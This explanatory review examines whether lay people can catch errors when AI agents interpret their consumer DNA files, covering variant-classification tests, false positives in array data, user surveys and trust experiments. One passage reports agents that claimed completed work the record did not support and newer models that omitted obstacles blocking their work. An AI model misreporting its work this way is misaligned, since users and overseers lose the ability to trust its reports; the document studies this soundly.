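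In the test by Basharat and colleagues, the models mostly erred on the side of caution. Even when told whether ClinVar listed the same protein change as harmful, GPT-4o labelled about 80% of pathogenic variants "likely pathogenic" and 72.5% of likely pathogenic ones uncertain. The answer key came from fixed rules for five criteria, so the test measured whether models followed those rules, not whether they agreed with experts. On the criterion that depends on the ClinVar listing, the hint raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores from almost zero to almost perfect. An agent that looks up the listing should avoid many of these errors.

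Another mistake is to credit a variant with evidence about a different one. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) reports that 26% to 30% of attempts to match a variant to a paper failed because papers name variants inconsistently or incompletely. The system was designed to withhold judgement in these cases, since a wrong match could be dangerous. Human submitters also match evidence to the wrong variant. ClinGeX found a ClinVar submission that cited a family as evidence for one variant in the gene *LRP6* when the family carried another. A user could catch some of these errors by searching the cited paper for the variant's name, but the paper may use a different name for the same variant.

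### Answers that change between runs

Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI “Drift” and “Nondeterminism” Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to decide whether each of 72 articles contained evidence about a variant and which way that evidence pointed. Repeating the test gave different results, and performance changed over time. A developer who tests a tool only once may therefore release it with a misleading accuracy figure.

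Asking an agent the same question twice is one of the few checks that require no knowledge of genetics. If it puts the same variant in two different classes, at least one is wrong. Two identical answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat a mistake. Lin and colleagues set Llama 3.1's randomness setting to zero and got the same answer in all 100 runs of each question, but only 33% of the answers were correct.

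### Putting risk into words

An agent that has the right percentage still has to explain it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as cancer and floods, each made up of 100 sampled probabilities. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase for how certain the prediction was. A calibration score of 1 meant that stronger phrases always went with higher numbers and that the model used the full range of phrases.

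GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases were also close to the percentages experts attach to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. All nine models overstated likelihood on average, GPT-5.4 by only about one point. Most of the others were small enough for people to run on their own computers. Someone who chooses a local model to keep their DNA private may therefore get a less accurate description of their risk.

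The models were much worse at conveying uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40, because they chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. A different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Supplying the exact figures did not help, so the models probably struggled to choose the words. A genome report could therefore use the same words for a penetrance estimate from 26 patients and one from thousands of carriers, and a lay reader would not know that the first was much weaker. The study restricted models to fixed phrases, so they might do better in free text.

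### What a reasoning trace leaves out

A model's correct answer is poor evidence that its explanation is also correct. Queen and colleagues took cases in which a model had chosen the correct criterion and checked whether its explanation matched the expert curators'. GPT-4o's explanations matched 48.6% of the time, or 70.4% when the prompt contained 30 worked examples. These figures are only a rough measure of how often the explanations were correct, because a second AI model did the comparing and sometimes erred, and an explanation can differ from the curators' and still be valid.

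A model can also cite the right figure and still misclassify a variant. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the figure relevant to the criterion in more than 95% of the explanations that Basharat and colleagues checked, yet it got about half of the classifications wrong. They checked only whether the explanation mentioned the figure, and a lay user would probably do the same. A fuller explanation can also mislead. In *Precision Grounding*, a genetics expert rated DeepSeek R1's variant summaries the most complete of four models', but GPT-4o's were more accurate.

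The most detailed evidence on how agents report their own work comes from outside genetics. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (November 2026) tested six agents on 48 hospital scenarios, some versions of which included a document altered to mislead them. Of the 502 serious errors the researchers traced, 227 arose when agents wrote the work product, 275 when they reported what they had done, and none when they retrieved information. The most common faults were unsupported certainty or denial (30%) and claims of completed work that the record did not support (26%).

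A list of the files an agent opened would not have shown which runs went wrong, because the agents opened the altered document in 83% of runs with a serious error and 83% of runs without one. Even with fixed rules and a second model as a checker, 17.4% of the runs with misleading information ended in a serious error. A genome agent's search journal could likewise look complete even when the agent's conclusion is false.

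Newer models sometimes report their failures less fully than older ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If a genome agent could not open a file or reach ClinVar and did not say so, the user might take "no harmful variants found" as the result of a completed check. A user can ask the agent to list every step that failed, but the agent might leave failures out of that list too, so a log recorded automatically by software would be better evidence.

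*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) presents an agent that separates fixed calculations from the model's reasoning, tries to disprove its own hypotheses and links every verdict to a specific piece of evidence. A user could follow these links to see the evidence for a verdict, but they would not show relevant studies that the agent never found.

### Do rarer errors make oversight less necessary?

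If agents keep improving, users will have fewer errors to catch. In the earlier example, an agent made 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the user caught 6, so 4 errors got through. If a better agent made only 1 error in 100 claims, at most 1 would get through, even if the user checked nothing. Measured by the number of errors that get through, improving the agent protects people more than training them to check it.

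Rarer errors are harder to notice, partly because the user's doubts about the agent are less often right. If the user still catches the same share of wrong claims and rejects the same share of correct ones, the share of rejections that are justified falls from 25% with the first agent to about 3% with the better one. Someone who finds that their objections are nearly always mistaken has good reason to stop objecting, and will then accept the one wrong claim as well. This does not make the better agent more dangerous overall, but the user's checking offers little protection against the errors that remain.

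Those errors may also be harder to recognise. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested agents that prepare survey data for analysis. Ministral 3 14B, the worst performer, produced plausible-looking files and code that ran without warnings. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistakes, one of which reversed the apparent effect of economic activity on income. Even weak agents can therefore make errors that are hard to spot, but a better agent makes fewer of the obvious mistakes that might make a user suspicious.

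A long report can be unreliable even when each claim is unlikely to be wrong. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The harm to the user depends on which claim is wrong. An error about caffeine metabolism is harmless, but an error about *BRCA1* could lead to unnecessary surgery or missed screening.

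A better model also cannot remove errors already in the file, such as an array's false positives for rare *BRCA* variants. An agent that read the file perfectly but took such a result at face value would still give a false warning. An agent could limit the harm by telling the user to get a confirmatory test before acting on the result.

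## What people have done with consumer DNA results

People were interpreting their own DNA files long before AI agents could do it for them. In late 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health service, as Wang, Cahill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Consumer use and response to online third-party raw DNA interpretation services*. 23andMe removed health information from its reports, but customers could still download their raw data and take it to a third-party interpretation service. One such service, Promethease, charged $5 to match a customer's variants with published research.

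Consumer DNA services did part of what an agent now does, so surveys of their users show what lay people do with this kind of information. The surveys rarely show whether someone noticed that a particular result was wrong.

### How often the raw data are wrong

*False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* comes from Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory in California. Its staff searched their records from 2014 to 2016 for patients whose consumer data had led a doctor or counsellor to order a test. They found 49 patients and could check 43 findings, of which 17 (40%) were false.

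The 40% is an average of very different rates. The laboratory confirmed all 13 findings of *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants that are relatively common in people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, and all four findings of a common cystic fibrosis variant. Of the 12 other *BRCA* findings, four were real but harmless, and eight were false but would have been pathogenic if real. Without the Ashkenazi and cystic fibrosis variants, 17 of 26 findings (65%) were false.

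Weedon and colleagues checked every variant that the arrays reported, whether or not anyone was worried about it. Sequencing confirmed more than 99% of positive results for common variants, but only 16% for variants with a frequency below 0.001%. The researchers also examined data from 21 people who had published both a 23andMe file and a genome sequence. Twenty of them had at least one false positive for a rare pathogenic variant.

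*Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* gives a third estimate, a false positive rate of up to 69% for harmful *BRCA* variants in people without Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry.

| Study | Positive results checked | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* | 43 findings sent to a clinical laboratory | 40% |
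| Weedon and colleagues | 4,757 very rare variants in UK Biobank | 84% |
| Weedon and colleagues | Harmful *BRCA* variants in 889 UK Biobank participants | 96% |
| *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* | Harmful *BRCA* variants in people without Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry | Up to 69% |

The rates differ mainly because the researchers chose their samples differently. Ambry saw only findings that had worried someone enough to order a test, and nearly a third of its patients had Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, so many had variants that arrays read well. In about half the cases, someone had copied the finding onto a form or into a clinic note, so a few of the "false positives" may be copying mistakes. The UK Biobank rate is as high as 96% largely because one of the two arrays wrongly flagged 695 of about 4,000 people.

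A user therefore can't apply one error rate to every finding. If the 21 published files are typical, an agent that searches a whole array file for rare harmful variants will nearly always find at least one that the person doesn't have. Reports from the testing companies are more reliable. Weedon and colleagues note that many companies do extra checks, including sequencing, on the variants they report to customers, but not on the thousands of other rare variants in the raw file that an agent reads.

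Interpretation services also added mistakes. Ambry's staff found eight variants labelled "increased risk" in the consumer data or by a third-party service. The laboratory classed seven as benign and one as uncertain. One of the benign variants, in *BRCA2*, appears in about 24% of copies of the gene, so roughly four in ten people have it. A user who looked up that frequency would have had reason to doubt the label.

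### What users of interpretation services did

In *Third-party interpretation of personal genetic data*, Nelson (2018) surveyed 1,137 customers of DNA testing companies, most of whom responded to posts on Facebook or Reddit in late 2017. About nine in ten had downloaded their raw data, and 94% of those had used at least one tool to interpret it. More than half of tool users had tried both health tools and ancestry or genealogy tools. In interviews, some said they had started with family history and tried a health tool out of curiosity.

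Among tool users, 88% were satisfied with the information they received, 35% were confused and 6% were upset. At least a fifth were therefore both satisfied and confused, so satisfaction is a poor sign that someone has understood a result. Most respondents answered about GEDmatch, a genealogy tool, but Nelson found similar reactions across tools.

Fifty-five percent of users then analysed their data with another tool. A second tool can't expose a false positive caused by an error in the data file, because it reads the same file. Many tools also draw on the same public databases.

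Only 15% of users had shared their results with a health care provider, though 29% of those who answered about Promethease had done so. In Wang and colleagues' 2016 survey of 321 users of interpretation services, 30% had shared theirs. Those interested mainly in their own health were far more likely to share results than those interested mainly in ancestry (47% compared with 9%).

Of the 57 people who had shared results only with a primary care doctor, 13 (23%) described a doctor who ignored the results, dismissed them or did not understand them. A doctor who dismisses a false positive without a test is right only by luck, and could harm the patient by doing the same with a real variant.

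Nelson also examined 23 interpretation tools and interviewed some of their developers. Several said their tool did not interpret anything and was only a bridge to the scientific literature. One said users could read the study behind a result and decide whether it met their own standard of good research. Another said the tool put a person's variant next to the published findings and left the user to combine them. Lay users therefore had to do the step that requires the most knowledge of genetics. An agent does that step for them, which is more convenient but makes it easier to overlook that someone needs to judge the evidence.

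### What genetic counsellors saw

*At-home genetic testing leads to misinterpretations of results* (Abdalla, 2018) describes a survey of 85 genetic counsellors by some of the researchers who surveyed users in 2016. Patients had contacted 53% of the counsellors after using a third-party interpretation service. The counsellors said these patients trusted the consumer results too much, overestimated their own understanding, and resisted correction.

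The 53% is a share of counsellors, so it doesn't measure how many users misread their results. A counsellor who had seen one such patient counts the same as one who had seen fifty. The patients were also unusual, since only 13 of 775 tool users (1.7%) in Nelson's survey had shared results with a medical geneticist or genetic counsellor, and 13 of 321 (4%) in the survey by Wang and colleagues had seen a genetic counsellor. Counsellors do not meet people who correctly ignored a false alarm, or people who believed a wrong result and never told anyone.

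Both user surveys recruited volunteers through social media, including groups devoted to particular tools, so they probably attracted enthusiasts. Someone who found the results useless or frightening and gave up would be less likely to belong to such a group. The surveys also relied on users' own accounts, and nobody checked their DNA results against a clinical test, so a user who had accepted a false positive and was pleased to know about it would count as satisfied.

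### How well people understand a correct report

The Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) study followed new customers of 23andMe and Pathway Genomics in 2012. In *How Well Do Customers … Comprehend Genetic Test Results?*, Ostergren, Gornick and colleagues (2015) showed 1,030 of them sample reports about invented people, in their testing company's format. On average, the customers correctly answered 79.1% of the questions about these reports.

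Customers did best when the report stated the answer directly. One report showed that a woman had a raised genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. Most customers (83.2%) correctly identified her absolute risk, but only 66.0% said that her risk was "much higher" than average, and the researchers marked "somewhat higher" as wrong. Customers had more trouble with recessive disease. Of those who saw a report on a carrier of phenylketonuria, a disorder that requires two altered copies of a gene, 71.0% correctly said that she most likely did not have the disease. Only 63.6% knew that her child would have a 25% chance of having it if the father was also a carrier.

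The customers were better prepared than most people. Nearly four in five had a college degree, and they averaged 4.7 out of 5 on a short numeracy test. But 37% did not reject the statement that most genetic disorders are caused by only one gene. Someone who believes this may readily accept an inflated risk from a single variant.

Customers who scored higher on numeracy or knowledge of genetics understood the reports better, but those who were more confident in their understanding did not understand them significantly better. One reason may be that nearly everyone was confident. Before seeing their results, 94.5% agreed that they could understand how their genes affect their health. According to HuffPost (2015), PGen customers were less confident in their understanding six months after reading their results than before. This drop is consistent with the counsellors' complaints about overconfidence,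 because confidence that starts very high can fall and still be too high, and because few customers see a counsellor.

Confidence also affects who asks for help. *Sharing behavior and health care utilization following direct-to-consumer genetic testing* describes a study that offered customers free genetic counselling. Customers who declined often felt they already understood their results. If confidence predicted understanding as poorly as it did in the PGen study, some of them were mistaken.

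The FDA made comprehension a condition for selling consumer health reports. In April 2017 it allowed 23andMe to report genetic risks for ten conditions. Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia* summarises one of the company's filings, in which 694 people took a comprehension test and scored above 90% overall. Another Innolitics summary of the company's filings gives average scores of 90.7% to 96.1% for the key concepts. These scores are higher than those in PGen, but the questions and reports were different, and 23andMe had to reach 90% before it could sell the reports.

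23andMe did not run a new comprehension test for its *BRCA* report, according to Innolitics. The company says the report uses the same concepts as earlier reports, which it had tested in a demographically diverse group. Those tests are reasonable evidence that customers understand general ideas, such as what a variant is, but weaker evidence that they understand how little a negative result means when the DNA test covers only a few variants.

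People who receive professional help also make mistakes. Martyn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer*, surveyed patients in Melbourne, or their parents and carers, after a counsellor or cancer specialist had explained the results of clinical testing to them. Of the 597 people who answered the question about their result, 511 (86%) recalled it correctly. Those 511 were only 43% of the 1,176 people the researchers contacted, and people with the highest incomes were more likely to return the survey.

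### Why comprehension scores do not measure oversight

In all of these tests, an answer counted as correct if it matched what the report or the clinic had said. Suppose 100 people read a report that wrongly states that a woman has a harmful *BRCA1* variant. If the test asks whether she has a raised risk of breast cancer and all 100 say yes, they score 100% for comprehension even though none of them caught the error.

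Comprehension still matters for oversight, because a reader who thinks "carrier" means "ill" can't tell whether an agent has made the same mistake. Judging by the PGen scores, roughly three in ten well-educated customers would struggle to catch this error in a report on an unfamiliar recessive disease.

One PGen question came closer to testing whether readers would check a report against their own knowledge. It described an obese man whose genetic risk of type 2 diabetes was somewhat lower than average. Only 59.2% answered correctly when asked about his genetic result. Ostergren and colleagues suggest that the others answered wrongly because they were thinking of his obesity, which customers knew to be a risk factor. But if an agent had told the same man that he was unlikely to get diabetes, the same knowledge could have helped him notice that the agent had left out his weight.

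### False alarms and missed risks

Some people have acted on results that were false or harmless. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* cites a report on several people who thought, because of a consumer test, that they or their child might have a potentially fatal inherited heart condition. Surgery or other medical action followed in some of these cases.

Ambry's staff describe a patient whose doctor was investigating a possible case of Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders. The patient brought a list of five "mutations" in two relevant genes, so the doctor ordered a test of 22 genes, which found nothing. The laboratory then obtained the original report, which came from a third-party service. The patient did not have the first variant, which would have been harmless anyway. Of the other four, three were benign and one was uncertain. The patient had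 good reason to investigate these genes because they matched the suspected disease, and this probably made the list more convincing.

Nonsurgical treatment can also do harm. One respondent to the survey by Wang and colleagues had seen several practitioners, some of whom recommended large numbers of supplements based on DNA results. The respondent said these had done more harm than good and called testing "probably one of the worst things I could have done."

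Cases of false reassurance are harder to find, because someone with a negative result has little reason to take another test. Ambry's records can't be used to measure how often this happens, since every patient in the study had a positive finding to check. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* instead estimated what a consumer test would miss if it covered only the three *BRCA* variants common in people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry. Among people without that ancestry, it would miss more than 90% of harmful variants in cancer genes that doctors could act on. Among people with that ancestry, it would still miss 10% of harmful *BRCA* variants. Horton and colleagues advise doctors to refer patients who meet the usual criteria for genetic testing, whatever a consumer test has found.

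### When users found something real

In an anonymous survey by Wang and colleagues, several people reported that they had discovered a real condition in their own data. The researchers did not check these anecdotes against medical records.

One respondent with failing eyesight found a variant that causes Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, an inherited form of vision loss. Several doctors, including a geneticist, had dismissed the results, but a neuro-ophthalmologist did further tests and made the diagnosis. Doctors had misdiagnosed the person's relatives for generations, sometimes with multiple sclerosis. Another respondent was diagnosed with hemochromatosis and began treatment. A third recognised that their aching legs were a reaction to a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and got better after stopping it.

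The person with failing eyesight already had a symptom that fitted the variant. That symptom makes a positive result much more likely to explain the illness, for the same reason that a confirmed carrier in the family makes a positive array result more credible. A healthy person who asks an agent to search for anything alarming has no such evidence. Symptoms alone are not enough, however, because the Ehlers–Danlos case shows that a service can wrongly attribute real symptoms to harmless variants.

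Two others reported harmful *BRCA* variants. One, who had no reason to suspect such a variant, said the information had saved their life. The other learned of a *BRCA1* variant through Promethease and chose to have preventive surgery. That person had consulted a doctor, a genetic counsellor and a surgeon, so someone probably ordered a confirmatory test, but the account does not mention one. If nobody did, the patient may be remembering a false alarm as a success.

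### Chatbots and the counsellors' position

More recent surveys cover chatbots, but mainly among people who have seen a genetic counsellor. The US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) presented two at its 2025 conference. In one, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine questioned 61 patients and parents. Of these, 44 had used a chatbot and 16 (26%) had used one for health questions, including questions about test results (NSGC, 2025). In the other, 358 of 383 patients (93.5%) said a chatbot could not give them the same information as their counsellor. Neither survey included people who rely on an agent instead of a counsellor, and they may think differently.

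First-hand accounts of chatbots are even less representative, since people are more likely to publish a striking failure or success than an ordinary answer. The newspaper columnist who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to grade the same heart data found that its grades were inconsistent, but one anecdote doesn't show how many other users would ask more than once.

In April 2026 the society adopted the position that counsellors who use AI tools remain responsible for checking the accuracy of the information and validating clinical interpretations, and should disclose their use of AI (NSGC, 2026). It calls for developers to work with counsellors and affected communities, test tools in diverse populations and report their limitations openly. It also holds that AI should complement counselling and not replace its human elements. The statement includes no guidance on how a lay user without a counsellor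 should check an AI's information and interpretations.

On the society's public website in May, Riconda (2026) addressed those users more directly, advising that AI tools may help explain general terms or prepare questions for a doctor, but may lack the medical and family history needed to interpret a personal result. A genetic counsellor can help judge whether an answer is accurate, complete and relevant. The society represents counsellors and so has an interest in recommending them, but the advice fits the evidence that some errors are not visible in a report.

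Riconda also suggests that users consider whether they can ask their question without including their name, full test report or raw data. US health privacy law may not apply when people enter their own information into a public AI tool, and a DNA file also reveals information about relatives. But leaving out the test report can also leave out the exact variant and the type of test, which the agent needs to answer correctly. Users can reduce this problem by giving the variant's identifier and saying whether the result came from an array, without uploading the whole file.

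## Experiments with lay people who use AI health advice

In an experiment, researchers can know which results are wrong and so measure how often people catch them. They seldom knew this in surveys of DNA customers. No published experiment appears to have had lay people check an AI's interpretation of genetic results for errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI advice about everyday complaints such as headaches, rashes and heartburn. People rejected between an eighth and three quarters of the inaccurate answers, probably depending largely on how obvious the mistake was.

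### People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

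The 1,298 participants lived in the UK, and most worked through two scenarios. They had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

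| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using a model (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from people using a model |

Using a chatbot did not help people choose what to do, and it made them worse at working out what might be wrong. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it had one match with the doctors' list.

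### Missing facts and misjudged answers

A conversation with a chatbot can go wrong because the user leaves out a fact the model needs or misjudges the answer. Only misjudging the answer is a failure of oversight. Researchers can roughly distinguish the two by reading the transcripts.

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with people, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, so in the remaining cases the user had no good answer to judge. People named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers, which means at most about half of those who had seen one used it.

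The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two other users sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent answers.

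The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, both of which a British user could recognise as wrong without medical knowledge. Some users corrected the course of a conversation after a mistake. One user appears to have deliberately withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. Two others seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

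*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites these results to argue that test scores don't measure the stage before someone has put the problem into a form a model can answer. This argument explains why models mentioned fewer relevant conditions in conversation, but not why people left out so many of the relevant conditions the models showed them.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct 34.0% of the time, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. If everything on the final lists came from the conversations, people dropped about 44% of the incorrect suggestions and 31% of the correct ones. This is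 a rough estimate, because nobody asked participants to check each suggestion and some may have just kept their answers short.

A genome agent reads the variants from a file, so its user has less to describe. But the user still has to supply symptoms and family history, and may leave them out. Choosing between a right and a wrong interpretation is probably harder for a rare variant than for a headache. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and note that results might differ for rare ones.

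The researchers also repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A developer who tests a genome agent on simulated lay users could therefore overestimate how well it would work with real ones.

### Do people trust inaccurate answers?

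Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers, which removes the problem of missing facts (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025). The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. Four doctors rated the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then chose 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 that doctors had written for the website.

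In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00 for high-accuracy answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were about equally likely to say they would seek medical attention after reading either kind.

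Clear writing may explain part of this. Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were terse and full of typing errors. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The 13% probably understates how often people would catch a plain error, because participants who accepted a "low-accuracy" answer may sometimes have been right. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the doctors rated it "maybe", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the human ones, whereas doctors who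 knew the source rated the AI's answers lower.

### Planted errors

Denecke and Gabarron (2026) come closer to measuring a catch rate in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Participants rated how much they agreed that each answer was accurate.

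Across the five inaccurate answers, participants disagreed 58% of the time, agreed 23% of the time and were neutral in the rest. They also disagreed with 14% of the accurate answers. Disagreement with the inaccurate answers varied widely. One told the user to ignore worsening heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous", a sweeping claim that many people know to be false, and 76.5% of participants rejected it. Only 41.7% rejected the plausible but inaccurate explanation that a headache with disturbed vision came from eye strain or dehydration, and 35.7% accepted it.

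The researchers decided which answers were accurate without asking a clinician. All participants also saw the conversations in the same order, so they may have become more suspicious as they went on.

| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, rough estimate | 44% | 31% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 13% | 5% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 58% | 14% |
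| Park and colleagues, outside health | 39% to 69% | 16% |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because the experiments gave participants different tasks. In every experiment, though, participants accepted many wrong answers, even though they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones and so did better than guessing.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a more hopeful result. Lay people decided how urgently someone needed care, with help from ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app, and frequently ignored incorrect recommendations, especially ChatGPT's. A well-performing app made their decisions more accurate overall, but ChatGPT did not.

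In all of these studies, participants had to rely on what they knew or could find. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, instead showed participants real hospital discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o and asked them to rate how much they trusted the AI. For some participants, the researchers had altered critical medical details in the AI's version, in three places for 338 business students and in six places for 563 online workers. Participants could have found the changes by carefully comparing the two texts.

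Both groups trusted the accurate version more, but the difference was smaller among people who said they habitually depended on AI. Among the online workers, the accurate version raised trust by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale for someone with average dependence. For someone whose dependence score was about half a point above average, the results imply no difference. People who give their DNA file to an agent may well be among the more dependent users.

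The small difference is partly due to the questions. Two of the four items in the online workers' trust score were general statements, such as "I trust AI tools", and someone could notice every error and still agree with them. The workers earned 50 cents each, so some may not have read closely. Dependence was also self-reported, so the experiment can't show that using AI makes people worse at checking it.

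### Education, confidence and long explanations

These experiments provide little evidence on whether educated or numerate people catch more errors. Denecke and Gabarron found that neither age nor self-rated health literacy predicted trust in the chatbot's advice, and they did not ask about education. Ahmed and colleagues found that online workers with a master's degree trusted the AI about as much as those with a bachelor's degree. Both results concern overall trust, not how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

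Neither study tested participants' numeracy, which matters more for a genome report than for advice about a rash. In the PGen study, customers with better numeracy understood correct DNA reports better. They might also be quicker to notice when a report gives a relative risk without a baseline.

People's confidence is a weak guide to whether they are right. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right course of action. But in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people judged factual claims with various kinds of help, average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

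Explanations often raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model gave an explanation but no sources, they answered correctly 78.2% of the time if the model was right and 17.2% if it was wrong. An explanation made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

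The length of an explanation has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were more confident in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to related questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

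A genome agent may write several pages about one variant, with gene functions, database names and statistics. If these results also apply to genome interpretation, the extra detail will make lay users more confident in a wrong risk figure. A link to a source could help, but only if users open it.

### No direct test in genomics

In most research on chatbots in genetics, experts have judged the answers or patients have said whether they like the tool. In *A comparative evaluation of ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4* (McGrath, Kozel and colleagues, 2024), genetic counsellors and clinical geneticists evaluated GPT-4's answers about three genes, *BRCA1*, *HFE* and *MLH1*. This measures the quality of the answers but not whether a patient would spot an error.

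*Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* describes interviews with patients who used a chatbot during testing for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. The patients found it useful and trusted it because they considered it objective. The researchers suggest that its apparent objectivity may have mattered more because hereditary cancer was unfamiliar to the patients. The researchers did not give patients wrong information to see whether they would notice, so their trust may have been justified.

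Professionals are much more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, only 5 of 199 respondents (2.5%) were confident in a chatbot's ability to disclose positive results or variants of uncertain significance. These responses are opinions about chatbots and don't measure which errors patients can catch.

Ahmed and colleagues used the nearest design. A genetic version could show participants a ClinVar entry beside an agent's summary that changes "uncertain significance" to "pathogenic". Participants could see that the words differ without knowing any genetics. But this would test only whether people notice a copying error, not whether they doubt a rare variant reported from an array or a penetrance figure estimated from badly affected families, because in those cases the agent's summary can match its source exactly.

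Another experiment could reuse the sample DNA reports from the PGen study, which tested how well people understood them. Replacing some with faulty reports would also test whether people can catch errors.

### How far the results apply to genome reports

The models in these experiments are old. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI responds that ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one Bean and colleagues tested. But *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which the newer ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such scores depend partly on how the test presents the cases.

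These catch rates may still apply to newer models. How often people catch wrong answers depends on how convincing those answers are, and a newer model's mistakes are likely to be at least as well written as GPT-3's. Newer models may ask more questions, which would help users supply missing facts more than it would help them judge the answer.

Participants also had little at stake, because they acted out symptoms they did not have in return for small payments or course credit. A person who reads that they have a 70% risk of cancer has a much stronger reason to check whether that is true. They may also be frightened, and none of these experiments reproduced that fear.

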